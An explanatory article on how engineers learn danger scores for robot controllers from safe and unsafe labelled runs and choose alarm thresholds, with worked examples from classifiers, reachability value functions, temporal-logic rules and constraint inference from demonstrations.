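# Calibrating safety constraints for learned robot controllers from labelled trajectories

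## What does it mean to calibrate a safety constraint from labelled trajectories?

A safety constraint is a condition that a robot must not break, such as keeping a set distance from people or keeping the coffee in the cup. Engineers usually write the condition as a formula. When they have no formula, they can learn the constraint from recordings of the robot at work, each of which a person or an instrument has marked safe or unsafe. A learning program uses these recordings to build a danger score, a number that rises as the robot's situation gets worse. Someone must then decide how high the score may go before the robot receives a warning, stops, or switches to a different controller. Calibrating the constraint means choosing this cut-off from labelled recordings, by checking which cut-off would have caught the dangerous runs and how many needless alarms it would have caused.

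A controller, also called a policy, is the rule that turns a robot's current state (its position, orientation and speed, say) or its sensor readings into the next command to its motors. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write it as u = π(x), where x is the state and u the command. In classical practice an engineer derives π from the physics of the machine, whereas a learned controller is fitted to data. One common method is behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats as ordinary regression on an expert's demonstrations, fitting a function that returns the expert's action for each state. This lets people demonstrate skills they cannot specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The other main method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the controller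 by trial and error towards a higher reward.

Neither reinforcement learning nor cloning a controller from demonstrations limits what the robot may do. For reinforcement learning without a model of the robot's dynamics, Schoellig and colleagues list the built-in guarantees as "none intrinsic". A cloned controller is dependable only near the states in the demonstrations, and a small early error can carry the robot away from them. Vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, have the same weakness. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting their failures, reports that such models succeeded on 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training and on 30–60% at new ones.

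### Limits that resist a formula

In control theory, the standard form of a safety limit is a function g of the state and the command that must stay at or below zero. For collision avoidance, g can be a safety margin minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, but g is harder to write for a spill. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles, which spills if the arm pulls up hard on the bottom. They also mention coffee poured so fast that it overflows, and a mug whose removal from a cupboard brings down the other dishes. People can easily recognise a spill in a photograph, but it is hard to specify which pixel values amount to one, and harder still to predict which tug on the bag will cause one.

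Complex physics is only one reason a safety constraint can be hard to specify. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the physical example of soft tissue that deforms under a surgical robot, but it also covers controllers that work directly from camera images, where nobody can say in advance which images will make a gripper drop its load, and drones flying near people, who differ in how fast they will let a drone fly. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a restaurant robot whose constraints depend on both physics and personal preference. Keeping its tray level depends on its speed, how the weight of the food is spread and what the robot touches, which are complex to model. One diner feels secure with the robot a foot or two away, while another wants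 it to stay further off. A better model of the robot would help keep the tray level, but it would not reveal the second diner's limit, which exists only as a judgement that a label can record.

### Runs, labels and unsafe states

A trajectory, or run, is the recorded sequence of actions and states (or observations) from one execution of a task. A label marks a run, or a moment in it, as safe or unsafe. In Feldman and colleagues' procedure, a run starts from conditions like those the robot will meet in service and ends when the robot reaches its goal, when time runs out, or when a human observer stops it as unsafe. The error state is the state at which the observer first judges the run unsafe. The unsafe set contains every state that the observer would judge unsafe. The runs reveal only a few points of this set, the error states, so the rest has to be inferred.

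How early the observer steps in changes what the labels mean. Nakamura and colleagues separate the states in which the failure has already happened from a larger set in which it will happen whatever the robot does next. After a sharp yank on a bag of Skittles, for example, a spill may be certain before anything falls out. An observer who waits for the spill marks states in the smaller set, while one who stops the run when a crash looks imminent marks earlier states, which makes the learned constraint more cautious.

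Designers of a camera-driven robot must also decide what to treat as the state. In one of Feldman and colleagues' experiments, each image had 50 by 50 pixels in three colours, or 7,500 numbers, most of which had no bearing on safety. They compressed each image to 400 numbers before comparing it with others. When a neural network computes a compact description like this from sensor data, the description is called a latent state. A world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Nakamura and colleagues use such a model to predict where a sequence of actions would lead without running it on the real robot and risking spilling more sweets.

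### The danger score and its threshold

A danger score assigns a number to each state or observation, with higher numbers for more danger. The score need not be a probability, as Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out about theirs in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Some groups reverse the sign (Nakamura and colleagues use negative values for failure), and multiplying their scores by −1 converts them to this convention. An alarm goes off at the first time t for which s(t) ≥ h, where s(t) is the score at time t and h is the threshold.

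A detector can make two kinds of error, each with its own rate. The miss rate is the share of unsafe runs that pass without an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe runs that set one off. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference. If one run in a hundred is unsafe, a detector that never gives an alarm is right 99% of the time but misses every unsafe run. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, observe that a system which always warns meets any target for misses but is useless. A low miss rate therefore means little unless the false alarm rate is also known.

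An alarm can alert a person, halt the robot, or trigger a safety filter, a component between the controller and the motors. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that changes the controller's command only when safety requires it. Some filters adjust the command slightly. Others switch to a fallback controller, which performs a manoeuvre, such as braking, that brings the robot to a state where it can remain safe.

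### Two separate jobs

Learning the score and choosing the threshold are different tasks, and most of the confusion about what a calibrated constraint guarantees comes from conflating them. The score ranks situations by danger, and the threshold sets the point in that ranking at which the alarm goes off. The units of the score hardly matter, because doubling both the scores and the threshold would set off the alarm on exactly the same runs. *SAFE* first trains a small network to give high scores to failed runs and low scores to successful ones, then sets the threshold from the scores of runs outside the training set. These runs are usually kept apart as a calibration set because a score tends to separate failures from successes better on the runs it was trained on than on new ones.

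Calibration can give two scores the same rate of missed failures, but one may still block more safe actions than the other. In a cooking experiment from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They built one score from camera images alone and another from images plus a touch sensor in the gripper. For each score, they chose the threshold that should let through about 12% of the pours that end in a spill. The thresholds were predicted failure probabilities of 0.02 for the camera-only score and 0.24 for the score with touch. With full bottles, both systems let 14% of pours go ahead. With empty bottles, where pouring does no harm, the camera-only system blocked 82% of pours and the system with touch blocked 40%.

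Calibration kept the miss rate near its target for both scores, but the poorer score caused more needless interventions. Luo and colleagues likewise report that when they deliberately made their scores worse, false alarms rose but misses did not. This is a strong reason to keep building the score separate from choosing the threshold. It also means that a low miss rate is limited evidence of the score's quality. The older practice, which Luo and colleagues describe, is to plot misses against false alarms for every possible threshold and pick a point where misses look low enough. This also separates the score from the threshold, but it gives no guarantee for runs outside the plotted data.

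### Who acted, and who judged

Sometimes every recording shows an expert doing the task safely, and the learner has to infer the unsafe set from what the expert avoided. Xie and colleagues, reviewing this line of work, justify it by noting that robots mostly operate within safe limits, so examples of violations are hard to collect. Many of the methods assume that the expert does the task as well as the hidden limits allow, so a detour is evidence that a constraint ruled out the more direct route.

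Feldman and colleagues instead show an observer the learned controller's own runs. They simulated 200 flights of a drone that steers by camera through a gate. One annotator, an author of the paper, watched the replays and stopped any flight that had veered too far to make it through, which gave 45 unsafe runs. These runs contain the controller's own mistakes, which an alarm will later have to catch and which an expert's demonstrations leave out. The labels also depend on one person's judgement of how far is too far.

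An instrument can supply the labels instead of an observer. In a second cooking task from Kim and colleagues, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax must stay below 72°C. A program labels a moment unsafe whenever the average brightness of the wax in a thermal camera's image passes a set level. A learned score is still useful because the instrument may not be available when the robot goes to work, and Kim and colleagues also test a robot that has only an ordinary camera. In a simulator, a program can label each image using the true position of every object.

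Labels can also apply to either a whole run or a moment within it. *SAFE* needs one label per run, which is easy to collect but cannot show whether an alarm came in time. In one of its examples, the robot works normally until it drops a pot halfway through, yet the label "failed" covers the whole run. Podolinsky and colleagues mark the time at which each failed run goes wrong and credit an alarm only if it comes no later than that, which is a stricter test than whether an alarm occurred at all. An observer who stops a run labels both the run as a whole and its error state.

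What the labels record also matters. *SAFE* counts a run as failed if the robot does not accomplish its task, and Podolinsky and colleagues also count it as a failure when a robot stalls until someone has to intervene. But a robot can fail to pick up a cup without endangering anybody. Results from these failure detectors are relevant to safety only to the extent that the failures they catch are harmful.

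### Two hundred runs past the shelves

In a hypothetical example, a mobile robot drives past shelves under a learned controller, and engineers have already learned a danger score for it from other data. An observer watches 200 new runs and stops any run in which the robot comes too close to a shelf. The observer stops 39 runs, leaving 161 safe ones, and all 200 form the calibration set. For now, we assume that every label is correct, although observers make mistakes and disagree.

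Each run boils down to one number, the highest danger score it reached before it ended, because an alarm goes off during the run exactly when that peak is at or above the threshold. Suppose ten of the runs have these peaks:

- unsafe runs: 0.91, 0.78, 0.64, 0.42
- safe runs: 0.70, 0.55, 0.47, 0.33, 0.21, 0.12

| Threshold | Misses among 4 unsafe runs | False alarms among 6 safe runs |
|---|---|---|
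| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold can only reduce misses and increase false alarms, or leave either unchanged. No threshold eliminates both here, because the unsafe run at 0.42 scores lower than three of the safe runs. Only a better score could change that order. Which row is best depends on how bad a scraped shelf is compared with a needless stop, which these numbers don't measure.

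Only 39 of the 200 runs in the full set are unsafe, so one extra miss raises the miss rate by 1/39, or about 2.6 percentage points, while one extra false alarm raises the false alarm rate by 1/161, or about 0.6 points. These rates also describe only past runs. A threshold of 0.40 caught every unsafe run in the small table, but the next unsafe run could peak at 0.35 and be missed. To say how often that will happen, we need an argument that connects the next unsafe run to the 39 on record. Conformal prediction provides one such argument, based on the ranks of those runs' scores.

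## How do safe and unsafe examples become a measure of danger?

The engineers with the 200 shelf runs already had a danger score before they chose a threshold. Engineers build such a score from labelled examples, and the method depends on what each label describes. If people have labelled single images as safe or unsafe, a classifier can learn to tell the two apart. If they have only labelled whole runs, the learning program must also work out which moment made a run unsafe. If engineers can already state the form of the rule, such as "stay at least some distance from the shelves", they only need the labels to set the distance.

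### Recognising a failure that has already happened

Nakamura and colleagues begin with a failure classifier, a small neural network that maps the latent state z to a number F(z). Its sign is flipped here to match the danger score, so a positive F(z) means the failure has already happened and a negative F(z) means it has not. For the Skittles task, they recorded 1,300 runs. The arm moved at random in 1,000, grasped the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled sweets in the other 150. They then marked by hand the images that showed a failure.

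Training adjusts the network to make this penalty as small as possible:

average over safe images of max(0, δ + F) + average over failure images of max(0, δ − F)

The margin δ is a positive number. With δ = 1, a safe image that scores −1.2 adds nothing to the penalty, one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and one that scores +0.3, on the wrong side of zero, adds 1.3. Without the margin, the network could eliminate the penalty by scoring every image zero. Because the formula averages each group separately, a few hundred images of spills carry the same total weight as many thousands of safe ones.

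The penalty disappears once an image is far enough on the correct side, so training doesn't make F rise steadily as a failure approaches. A mug in the middle of a table and a mug at its edge can get the same score. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to classifiers on latent states and instead uses similarity to a picture of the failure.

### From failing to bound to fail

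An alarm that waits for sweets on the table comes too late to save them. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use the classifier to train a second function, the safety value function. It gives the worst score that the robot will reach from its present state even if it does everything it can to avoid failure. The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a failure has become unavoidable. In the danger-score convention, the function D satisfies

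D(z) = max{ F(z), minₐ D(z′) }

Here z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts if the robot takes action a. The minimum selects the action with the lowest danger score, so a state counts as dangerous only if every available action leads to danger. The maximum keeps the higher of the current failure score and the lowest score still available later, so a failure counts whatever happens afterwards. Because D appears on both sides of the equation, high scores spread backwards from failures to the states that lead to them.

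Suppose a wheeled robot is approaching a flight of stairs. The classifier gives −0.8 on the landing, −0.5 at the top step and +1 after a fall. At the top step the robot is moving too fast to stop, so every action ends in a fall and the value function is D = max{−0.5, 1} = 1. On the landing it can still brake and stay at −0.8, so D = max{−0.8, −0.8} = −0.8. The classifier scores the top step as safe because the robot has not fallen yet, but the value function gives it the same value as the fall.

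Computing D exactly is out of reach when the latent state has hundreds of dimensions. Nakamura and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with no further runs on the real robot, and they change the equation slightly:

D(z) = (1 − γ) F(z) + γ max{ F(z), minₐ D(z′) }

The discount γ, a number just below 1, is included because the original equation can have many solutions. For a stopped robot that can only stay where it is, D = max{−0.8, D} holds for every D from −0.8 upwards, but the discounted equation has only the solution −0.8. Discounting also weakens the influence of distant failures. With γ = 0.9, a state one step before an unavoidable fall scores 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.85. If the states before it also have F = −0.5 and no way to avoid the fall, the state eleven steps before the fall scores about −0.03, so it looks barely safe even though the fall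 is certain.

The method also produces a fallback controller, which takes the action with the lowest predicted D. In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. On a recorded sequence that ended with both red blocks down, the classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28. The value function, trained on the same labels, flagged the sequence from step 14, when the blocks began to tip, though this is a single example.

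### What the latent state leaves out

A value function depends on the predictions used to train it. Nakamura and colleagues checked theirs on a simulated car for which they could calculate the exact answer. It wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. They then retrained the world model on runs in which the car only drove straight or turned left, and the value function began to flag states from which a right turn would have avoided the crash. That mistake causes needless interventions. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, warn about the opposite mistake, in which an optimistic world model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, so the danger score stays low and the intervention comes late.

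Sensors that miss something important can cause the same optimism. In the rice-pouring task, Kim and colleagues found that a simple classifier on camera images recognised spills with 99.4% accuracy once they had happened. Spills were harder to predict because the camera could not show whether the bottle was full. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model put the chance of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one, but made that mistake only once when the touch sensor was added.

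In the wax task, ordinary camera images were a poor guide even to whether the current state was safe. The simple classifier's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. A safety filter trained on these images failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials, while a filter that also used the thermal camera succeeded in every trial. More labels would not have closed this gap, because two pans at different temperatures can look the same to an ordinary camera.

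A danger can also be visible in the image but missing from the latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball moving through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block that only the camera could detect. They labelled an action hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. Because the label includes the braking, an ordinary classifier can learn to predict whether the ball can still stop, without using a recursive equation. However, its prediction applies only to that braking manoeuvre, whereas the value function is based on the best escape.

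Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use the safety labels in training: to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, to help train the world model itself, or to train a separate image encoder that serves only the filter. To measure how well the latent states from each method kept safe and hazardous actions apart, they grouped similar pairs of latent state and action into cells. They defined the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contained a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to stop every recorded hazard, because refusing a hazardous action means refusing everything else in its cell.

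They then trained the same type of classifier on each latent state, without the cells, and calibrated each one to let through about 2% of hazardous actions:

| Where the labels entered | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% |
| World model trained with the labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% |
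| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% |

All three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, but the one built on the finished world model missed 15% of those caused by the block. Its latent state contained almost no information about the block, and its overall miss rate was low because it detected hazards caused by the walls. An overall miss rate can be low even when the score barely detects one type of accident. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, so the ranking of the designs may not hold for other robots.

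### Finding the bad moment when only the run has a label

Labelling images one by one is slow, and sometimes no single image shows whether the behaviour was safe. For example, a car may briefly leave its lane to avoid a pothole. A person who watches the whole drive can judge whether this was acceptable, even if they cannot say how long a car may stay outside its lane. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) starts from such judgements of whole runs and estimates how much each step contributed to a rejection.

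They assume that a violation is permanent, so a run that has broken the constraint cannot repair itself later. The probability that a run is still acceptable can then only stay level or fall, and they write it as a product with one factor per step:

P(no violation so far) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the step added little evidence of a violation and near 0 when the probability dropped sharply at that step. If a four-step run has the factors 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.97, the product is 0.094, and the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop. Taking −log p for each step turns the factors into values that can be added, here 0.01, 0.02, 2.30 and 0.03, and their running total serves as a danger score.

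A neural network computes each factor from the current state, the current action and a summary of the run so far. The labels apply only to the product of the factors. For an accepted run, training pushes the product towards 1, which requires every factor to be near 1. For a rejected run, the product has to be small, so at least one factor must be low. The network would get accepted runs wrong if it gave low factors to steps that also occur in them, so it tends to give low factors to steps that occur mainly in rejected runs.

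Comparing safe and unsafe trajectories shows what distinguishes them, which may not be what caused the violation. Low and colleagues therefore describe the learned costs as stand-ins and do not claim to recover the true costs. In their simulated tasks, a violation occurred when a hidden counter exceeded 25, and the learned costs usually peaked near the step where this happened.

In most of their experiments, Low and colleagues gave the network more than one label per run. In the longer tasks, they added checkpoint labels showing whether the run was still acceptable at every twentieth step. If a run passes at step 20 and fails at step 40, the violation must have happened between those steps, which narrows the search a good deal. They also tried final labels alone on four tasks, with 5,000 labelled runs for each. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, averaged 50.8 on the hidden counter,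 about twice the limit. With checkpoints and only 1,000 labelled runs, it had averaged 21.3. On a four-legged robot, the two kinds of label gave nearly equal results, so the value of checkpoints depends on the task.

In one small experiment, also with HalfCheetah, a person supplied the labels. The annotator watched runs of 150 steps and rejected any in which the runner fell forwards or backwards. The researchers switched off the usual reward for speed, so the controller learned from these judgements alone. They used 100 labelled runs for each of three seeds (separate trainings from different random starting points). The annotator then judged ten new runs per seed without knowing which method had produced them. With TraCeS, 66.7% of runs stayed upright, compared with 50.0% for an earlier method, RLSF, and 33.3% for a simpler network that learns a cost for each step and a limit on the total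 cost.

These percentages correspond to 20, 15 and 10 upright runs out of 30. The standard deviation across seeds was 17 percentage points for TraCeS and 26 for the simpler network, so the ranking of the methods could easily change in a larger trial. The experiment shows that a controller can learn something useful about balance from 100 pass-or-fail judgements. It tested only the controller trained on the costs, not whether the costs could reliably warn of danger while a robot is running.

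### Fitting the numbers in a readable rule

A neural network's score gives an engineer little to inspect. The alternative is to write the rule as a formula with blanks and use the labelled runs to fill them in. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules that combines measurements, such as distance or speed, with words like "always" and "eventually". Each formula is true or false for a given run, and also has a robustness value, which is positive when the run satisfies the rule and negative when the run breaks it. For "always stay at least c away", the robustness is the smallest distance during the run minus c. "Always" takes the minimum over time because one bad moment breaks the rule, while "eventually" takes the maximum. Reversing the sign gives a danger score, c minus the smallest distance.

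Suppose an observer has labelled six runs of a robot near a person. The robot's smallest distance from the person, in metres, was 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45 in the unsafe runs and 0.60, 0.80 and 1.10 in the safe ones. Any minimum distance c above 0.45 and up to 0.60 separates the two groups. The labels give no reason to choose 0.46 over 0.60, although a robot that may come as close as 0.46 m will behave quite differently from one that must stay at least 0.60 m away.

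Now suppose the closest safe run came within 0.40 metres instead of 0.60. It passed nearer to the person than one of the unsafe runs did, and no c can separate the groups:

| Minimum distance c | Unsafe runs accepted | Safe runs rejected | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 m | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1/6 |
| 0.43 m | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.50 m | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/6 |

*Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) fits a rule by minimising the average in the last column. That average is the same for 0.38 and 0.50 because it counts a missed danger as no worse than a needless stop, though few people standing next to the robot would agree with that weighting. The conflict may also mean that the formula lacks a measurement. If the robot passed slowly at 0.40 metres and quickly at 0.45, a rule that allows close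 passes only at low speed could fit all six runs. Otherwise, the observer may have labelled the runs inconsistently, which no formula can fix.

Yifru and Baheri alternate between fitting the rule and training the controller. They begin with ten safe and ten unsafe runs, fit the rule to them, and train a controller by reinforcement learning to satisfy it. They then label 50 runs of the new controller and fit the rule again. The loop ends when a large enough share of the new runs is safe, 90% in two of their simulated tasks and 75% in the third. On average it took 9, 17 and 6 rounds, or roughly 470, 870 and 320 labels including the first twenty. The method is meant to use labels from a human expert, but in these experiments a program applied the true rule to produce them, so the results assume labels without mistakes.

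The fitted rules are readable, so anyone can compare them with the true ones. For HalfCheetah, the learned speed limit was 3.35, against a true limit of 3.21. The learned limit still classified every labelled run correctly, so no run had a top speed between the two. A controller that ran at 3.3 would satisfy the learned limit but break the true one.

In another task the robot had to avoid eight circular hazards, and the values to be learned were the 16 coordinates of their centres. One learned centre was about 0.6 units from the true one, more than the hazard's radius of 0.4. None of the other learned circles covers the gap, so a robot could drive over the middle of that hazard without breaking the learned rule. Plotting the circles on a map makes the gap obvious, but the rule's error rate on labelled runs would not have revealed it, since it was only about 5% when averaged over safe and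 unsafe runs.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Readability | Warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure classifier | Labelled images or states | Low | Only if the labels mark earlier moments |
| Safety value function | A failure classifier and a world model trained on varied runs | Low | Yes, as far as the predictions are right |
| TraCeS | Labelled runs, preferably with checkpoints | Shows which steps raised the score | Not by design |
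| Temporal-logic rule | Labelled runs, a formula with blanks, and the measurements it uses | High | Through the shrinking margin |

The temporal-logic rule looks the most attractive where it applies, because engineers can check and correct it by hand. It applies only when somebody can write the formula and the robot can measure the quantities in it, which excludes the bag of Skittles. For failures that people can recognise but not define, a classifier is the natural place to start, and the value function is worth the extra work when the robot needs time to react. TraCeS makes sense when an observer can only judge the run as a whole. Its score estimates whether the run so far has broken the constraint, and the reinforcement-learning program estimates future costs in a separate step.

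Engineers can also combine the methods. Nakamura and colleagues use a classifier for F(z) in the recursive equation, but reachability analysis traditionally uses the distance to an obstacle, so the margin of a fitted rule could also serve as F(z). Other scores, such as closeness to the nearest recorded error state and learned barrier functions, need less training or different data. A barrier function defines a boundary that the controller must not cross.

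### Why a good ranking still needs a threshold

Even if a score ranks every unsafe run above every safe one, it still needs a threshold to separate the two groups. The simpler network that Low and colleagues used for comparison has to learn a limit along with its costs, because a total cost of 30 could be safe or unsafe depending on the limit.

Using a value function does not avoid this problem in practice, although in theory zero separates the states from which the robot can still avoid failure from those in which it cannot. Nakamura and colleagues had their filter step in earlier, at a danger score of −0.4 in the block simulation and −0.3 on the real arm. They explain that engineers often leave such a gap to allow for numerical errors and delays. Discounting is another reason to leave a gap, as the stairs example showed. They chose both thresholds by hand and did not state a miss rate for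 either.

A poorly chosen threshold can keep a robot from doing its job. In the block task, Nakamura and colleagues also tested SQRL, a filter that estimates the risk of a violation and steps in when that risk reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, blocks fell in 28% of 50 runs and the robot failed to finish the job in another 4%. Halving the threshold to 0.05 reduced falls only to 22%, while unfinished runs rose to 70%. Someone who saw both thresholds simply as "low risk" would not have expected the lower one to make the robot nearly useless.

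A fitted rule such as "stay at least c away" already includes its threshold, the distance c. Engineers can therefore easily forget to check c on runs that weren't used to fit it, as they must with any other threshold.

The threshold must also be calibrated on the score that triggers the alarm. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate a threshold on their similarity score, which measures how closely the present state resembles a failure, but their filter applies it to the value function, which predicts how closely the robot will come to resemble one. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the similarity score and assume the error in the value function is small. Calibrating the value function directly would require examples labelled by whether failure had already become unavoidable, which an observer can seldom tell from a picture.

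## What can be inferred when every demonstration is safe?

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues note in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) that almost every car manufacturer keeps data from its test drives. Nobody would crash cars deliberately to add unsafe examples to that data. What engineers can infer from safe runs alone depends on what else they know. If they know what the expert was trying to achieve, they can use the expert's detours as evidence of a constraint. If they know how the robot moves but not what the expert wanted, they can draw a boundary around the states the expert visited and keep the robot inside it.

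### A detour as evidence

A delivery robot, for example, might have to get from the bottom left to the bottom right of a three-by-three grid of tiles. It moves one tile at a time, up, down or sideways, and each move incurs a 2-point penalty. The shortest route takes two moves, through the bottom-middle tile. In every demonstration, however, the expert goes up to the middle row, across it and back down, which takes four moves and adds 4 points to the penalty. The detour would make sense if the bottom-middle tile were off limits.

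Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a probability. They assume that the expert prefers routes with a higher reward but does not always choose the best one. If every action has a predictable result, the probability of a route ξ under a set of constraints C is

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ breaks no constraint in C, and 0 otherwise

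Here R(ξ) is the total reward of the route. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the routes that C allows, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood of C is the product of the demonstrations' probabilities. Adding a constraint leaves the rewards unchanged and cannot increase Z(C). The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding any route the expert took.

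Eleven routes across the nine tiles reach the goal without visiting a tile twice. With no constraints, the two-move route is e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as the expert's route, because it loses 4 fewer points.

| Tiles off limits | Routes left | Probability of the expert's route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1.7% |
| Bottom middle | 4 | 94.8% |
| Top middle | 4 | 1.7% |
| Both | 1 | 100% |

The last row's perfect fit to the demonstrations is a poor reason to believe it, because a program that could forbid anything would always get the best fit by forbidding everything the expert never did. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the next one would barely improve the fit. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted routes match the observed ones exactly.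 On the tiles, forbidding the bottom middle reduces the divergence by 4.0, and then forbidding the top middle reduces it by only 0.05. Their stopping threshold is 0.1, so the program would stop after the first tile.

### Dangers that leave no trace

Now suppose a glass display stands on the top-middle tile. The demonstrations would look much the same, because an expert moving along the bottom of the floor has no reason to go up there. Scobee and Sastry saw this happen on a simulated nine-by-nine grid. The true rules banned moving diagonally up and to the left, but 100 demonstrations from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right showed no sign of the ban, since that move leads away from the goal.

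More runs of the same task would hardly help, but a different task could. For example, the expert might have to travel from the top left to the top right. If the expert drives straight across, the top-middle tile must be safe, whereas a detour would mean the tile is probably off limits. Without such a demonstration, a robot that relies on the inferred constraint might drive into the display when making a delivery along the top row.

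A detour can also have several explanations. Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" for anything that the expert's system cannot or may not do. In their example of a car, the law forbids speeds above 100 km/h and the engine cannot accelerate the car faster than 4 m/s². Both limits would show up in the same way, although only the speed limit concerns safety. The assumed reward might also be wrong. If the expert took the middle row because the floor was smoother there, the program would still mark the bottom-middle tile as off limits. Different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so these methods generally assume that the reward is known.

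Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings of people walking. They first estimated a reward from people crossing an empty floor, then added an obstacle and recorded 16 volunteers walking around it. From these walks, the program correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It missed some of the cells the obstacle occupied, although the cells it did find made the missed ones unlikely to be visited. It also wrongly marked three other cells. Lowering the stopping threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle at the risk of more false marks.

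### When the expert breaks the rule

The likelihood above assumes that the expert never violates a constraint. If the expert crosses the bottom-middle tile in one run out of a hundred, a constraint on that tile gives the whole set of demonstrations a probability of zero. The program then cannot select that constraint, even if the other 99 runs all detour around the tile.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning extends constraint inference to continuous positions and speeds, and it often replaces the strict rule with a softer one. A neural network gives each state and action a feasibility φ between 0 and 1, and training alternates between two steps. Reinforcement learning first finds a controller that earns as much reward as it can under the current constraint. The program then compares that controller's runs with the expert's. It raises φ where the expert goes and lowers it where only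 the controller goes, gradually putting those regions off limits.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods on five simulated robots and a highway-driving task. They chose the true limits themselves, so they could count how often the learned controllers broke them. HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner from the earlier experiments, finds it easier to run backwards than forwards, so here the limit stopped it from going back beyond a certain point. MECL extends Scobee and Sastry's likelihood to continuous states, and VICRL learns a range of plausible constraints instead of one. BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert's runs from the learner's, while GACL subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the learner strays from the expert's behaviour. Even when every demonstration obeyed the limit, many of the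 learned controllers did not:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Pendulum | Swimmer | Highway, distance to other cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 0% | 100% | 42% | 19% |
| BC2L | 47% | 58% | 84% | 33% |
| MECL | 40% | 73% | 88% | 41% |
| VICRL | 0% | 39% | 59% | 31% |

The percentages are shares of test runs that broke the true limit. GACL's low figure on the highway is less impressive than it looks, because its car often drove off the road.

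Liu and colleagues then made the experts take random actions while recording, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of their demonstrations contained a violation. The learned controllers broke the limit more often as this share rose. GACL and BC2L were affected most. MECL was affected least, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. Even with violation-free demonstrations, it broke the limit in 40% of HalfCheetah runs.

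A program produced the clean data sets by checking each run against the true limit and discarding every run that broke it. When engineers don't know the limit, somebody has to judge which runs are unsafe and remove them, so even a data set with no unsafe runs depends on that person's judgement.

A controller can also behave well under the wrong constraint. Liu and colleagues tested methods on small grids, where they could draw the learned constraint beside the true one. Most methods produced controllers that closely matched the expert, but the learned constraints were usually larger than the true ones and ruled out safe cells. An engineer who only watched the controller would not notice this until a new task required one of those cells.

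### Asking for a chosen confidence

With few demonstrations, many constraints fit about equally well, and the user may prefer a stricter one to be safe. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and the program then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

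They interpret φ as the share of people who would judge a run safe, and describe their uncertainty about it with a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of probability curves between 0 and 1. Its two parameters work like counts of evidence for and against, each with one added. Suppose three similar demonstrations support a run and nothing counts against it, so the parameters are 4 and 1. The average value of φ is then 0.8. At 90% confidence, the method instead uses a more cautious value, 0.56, which φ has a 90% chance of exceeding. With 19 supporting demonstrations, this value would rise to 0.89.

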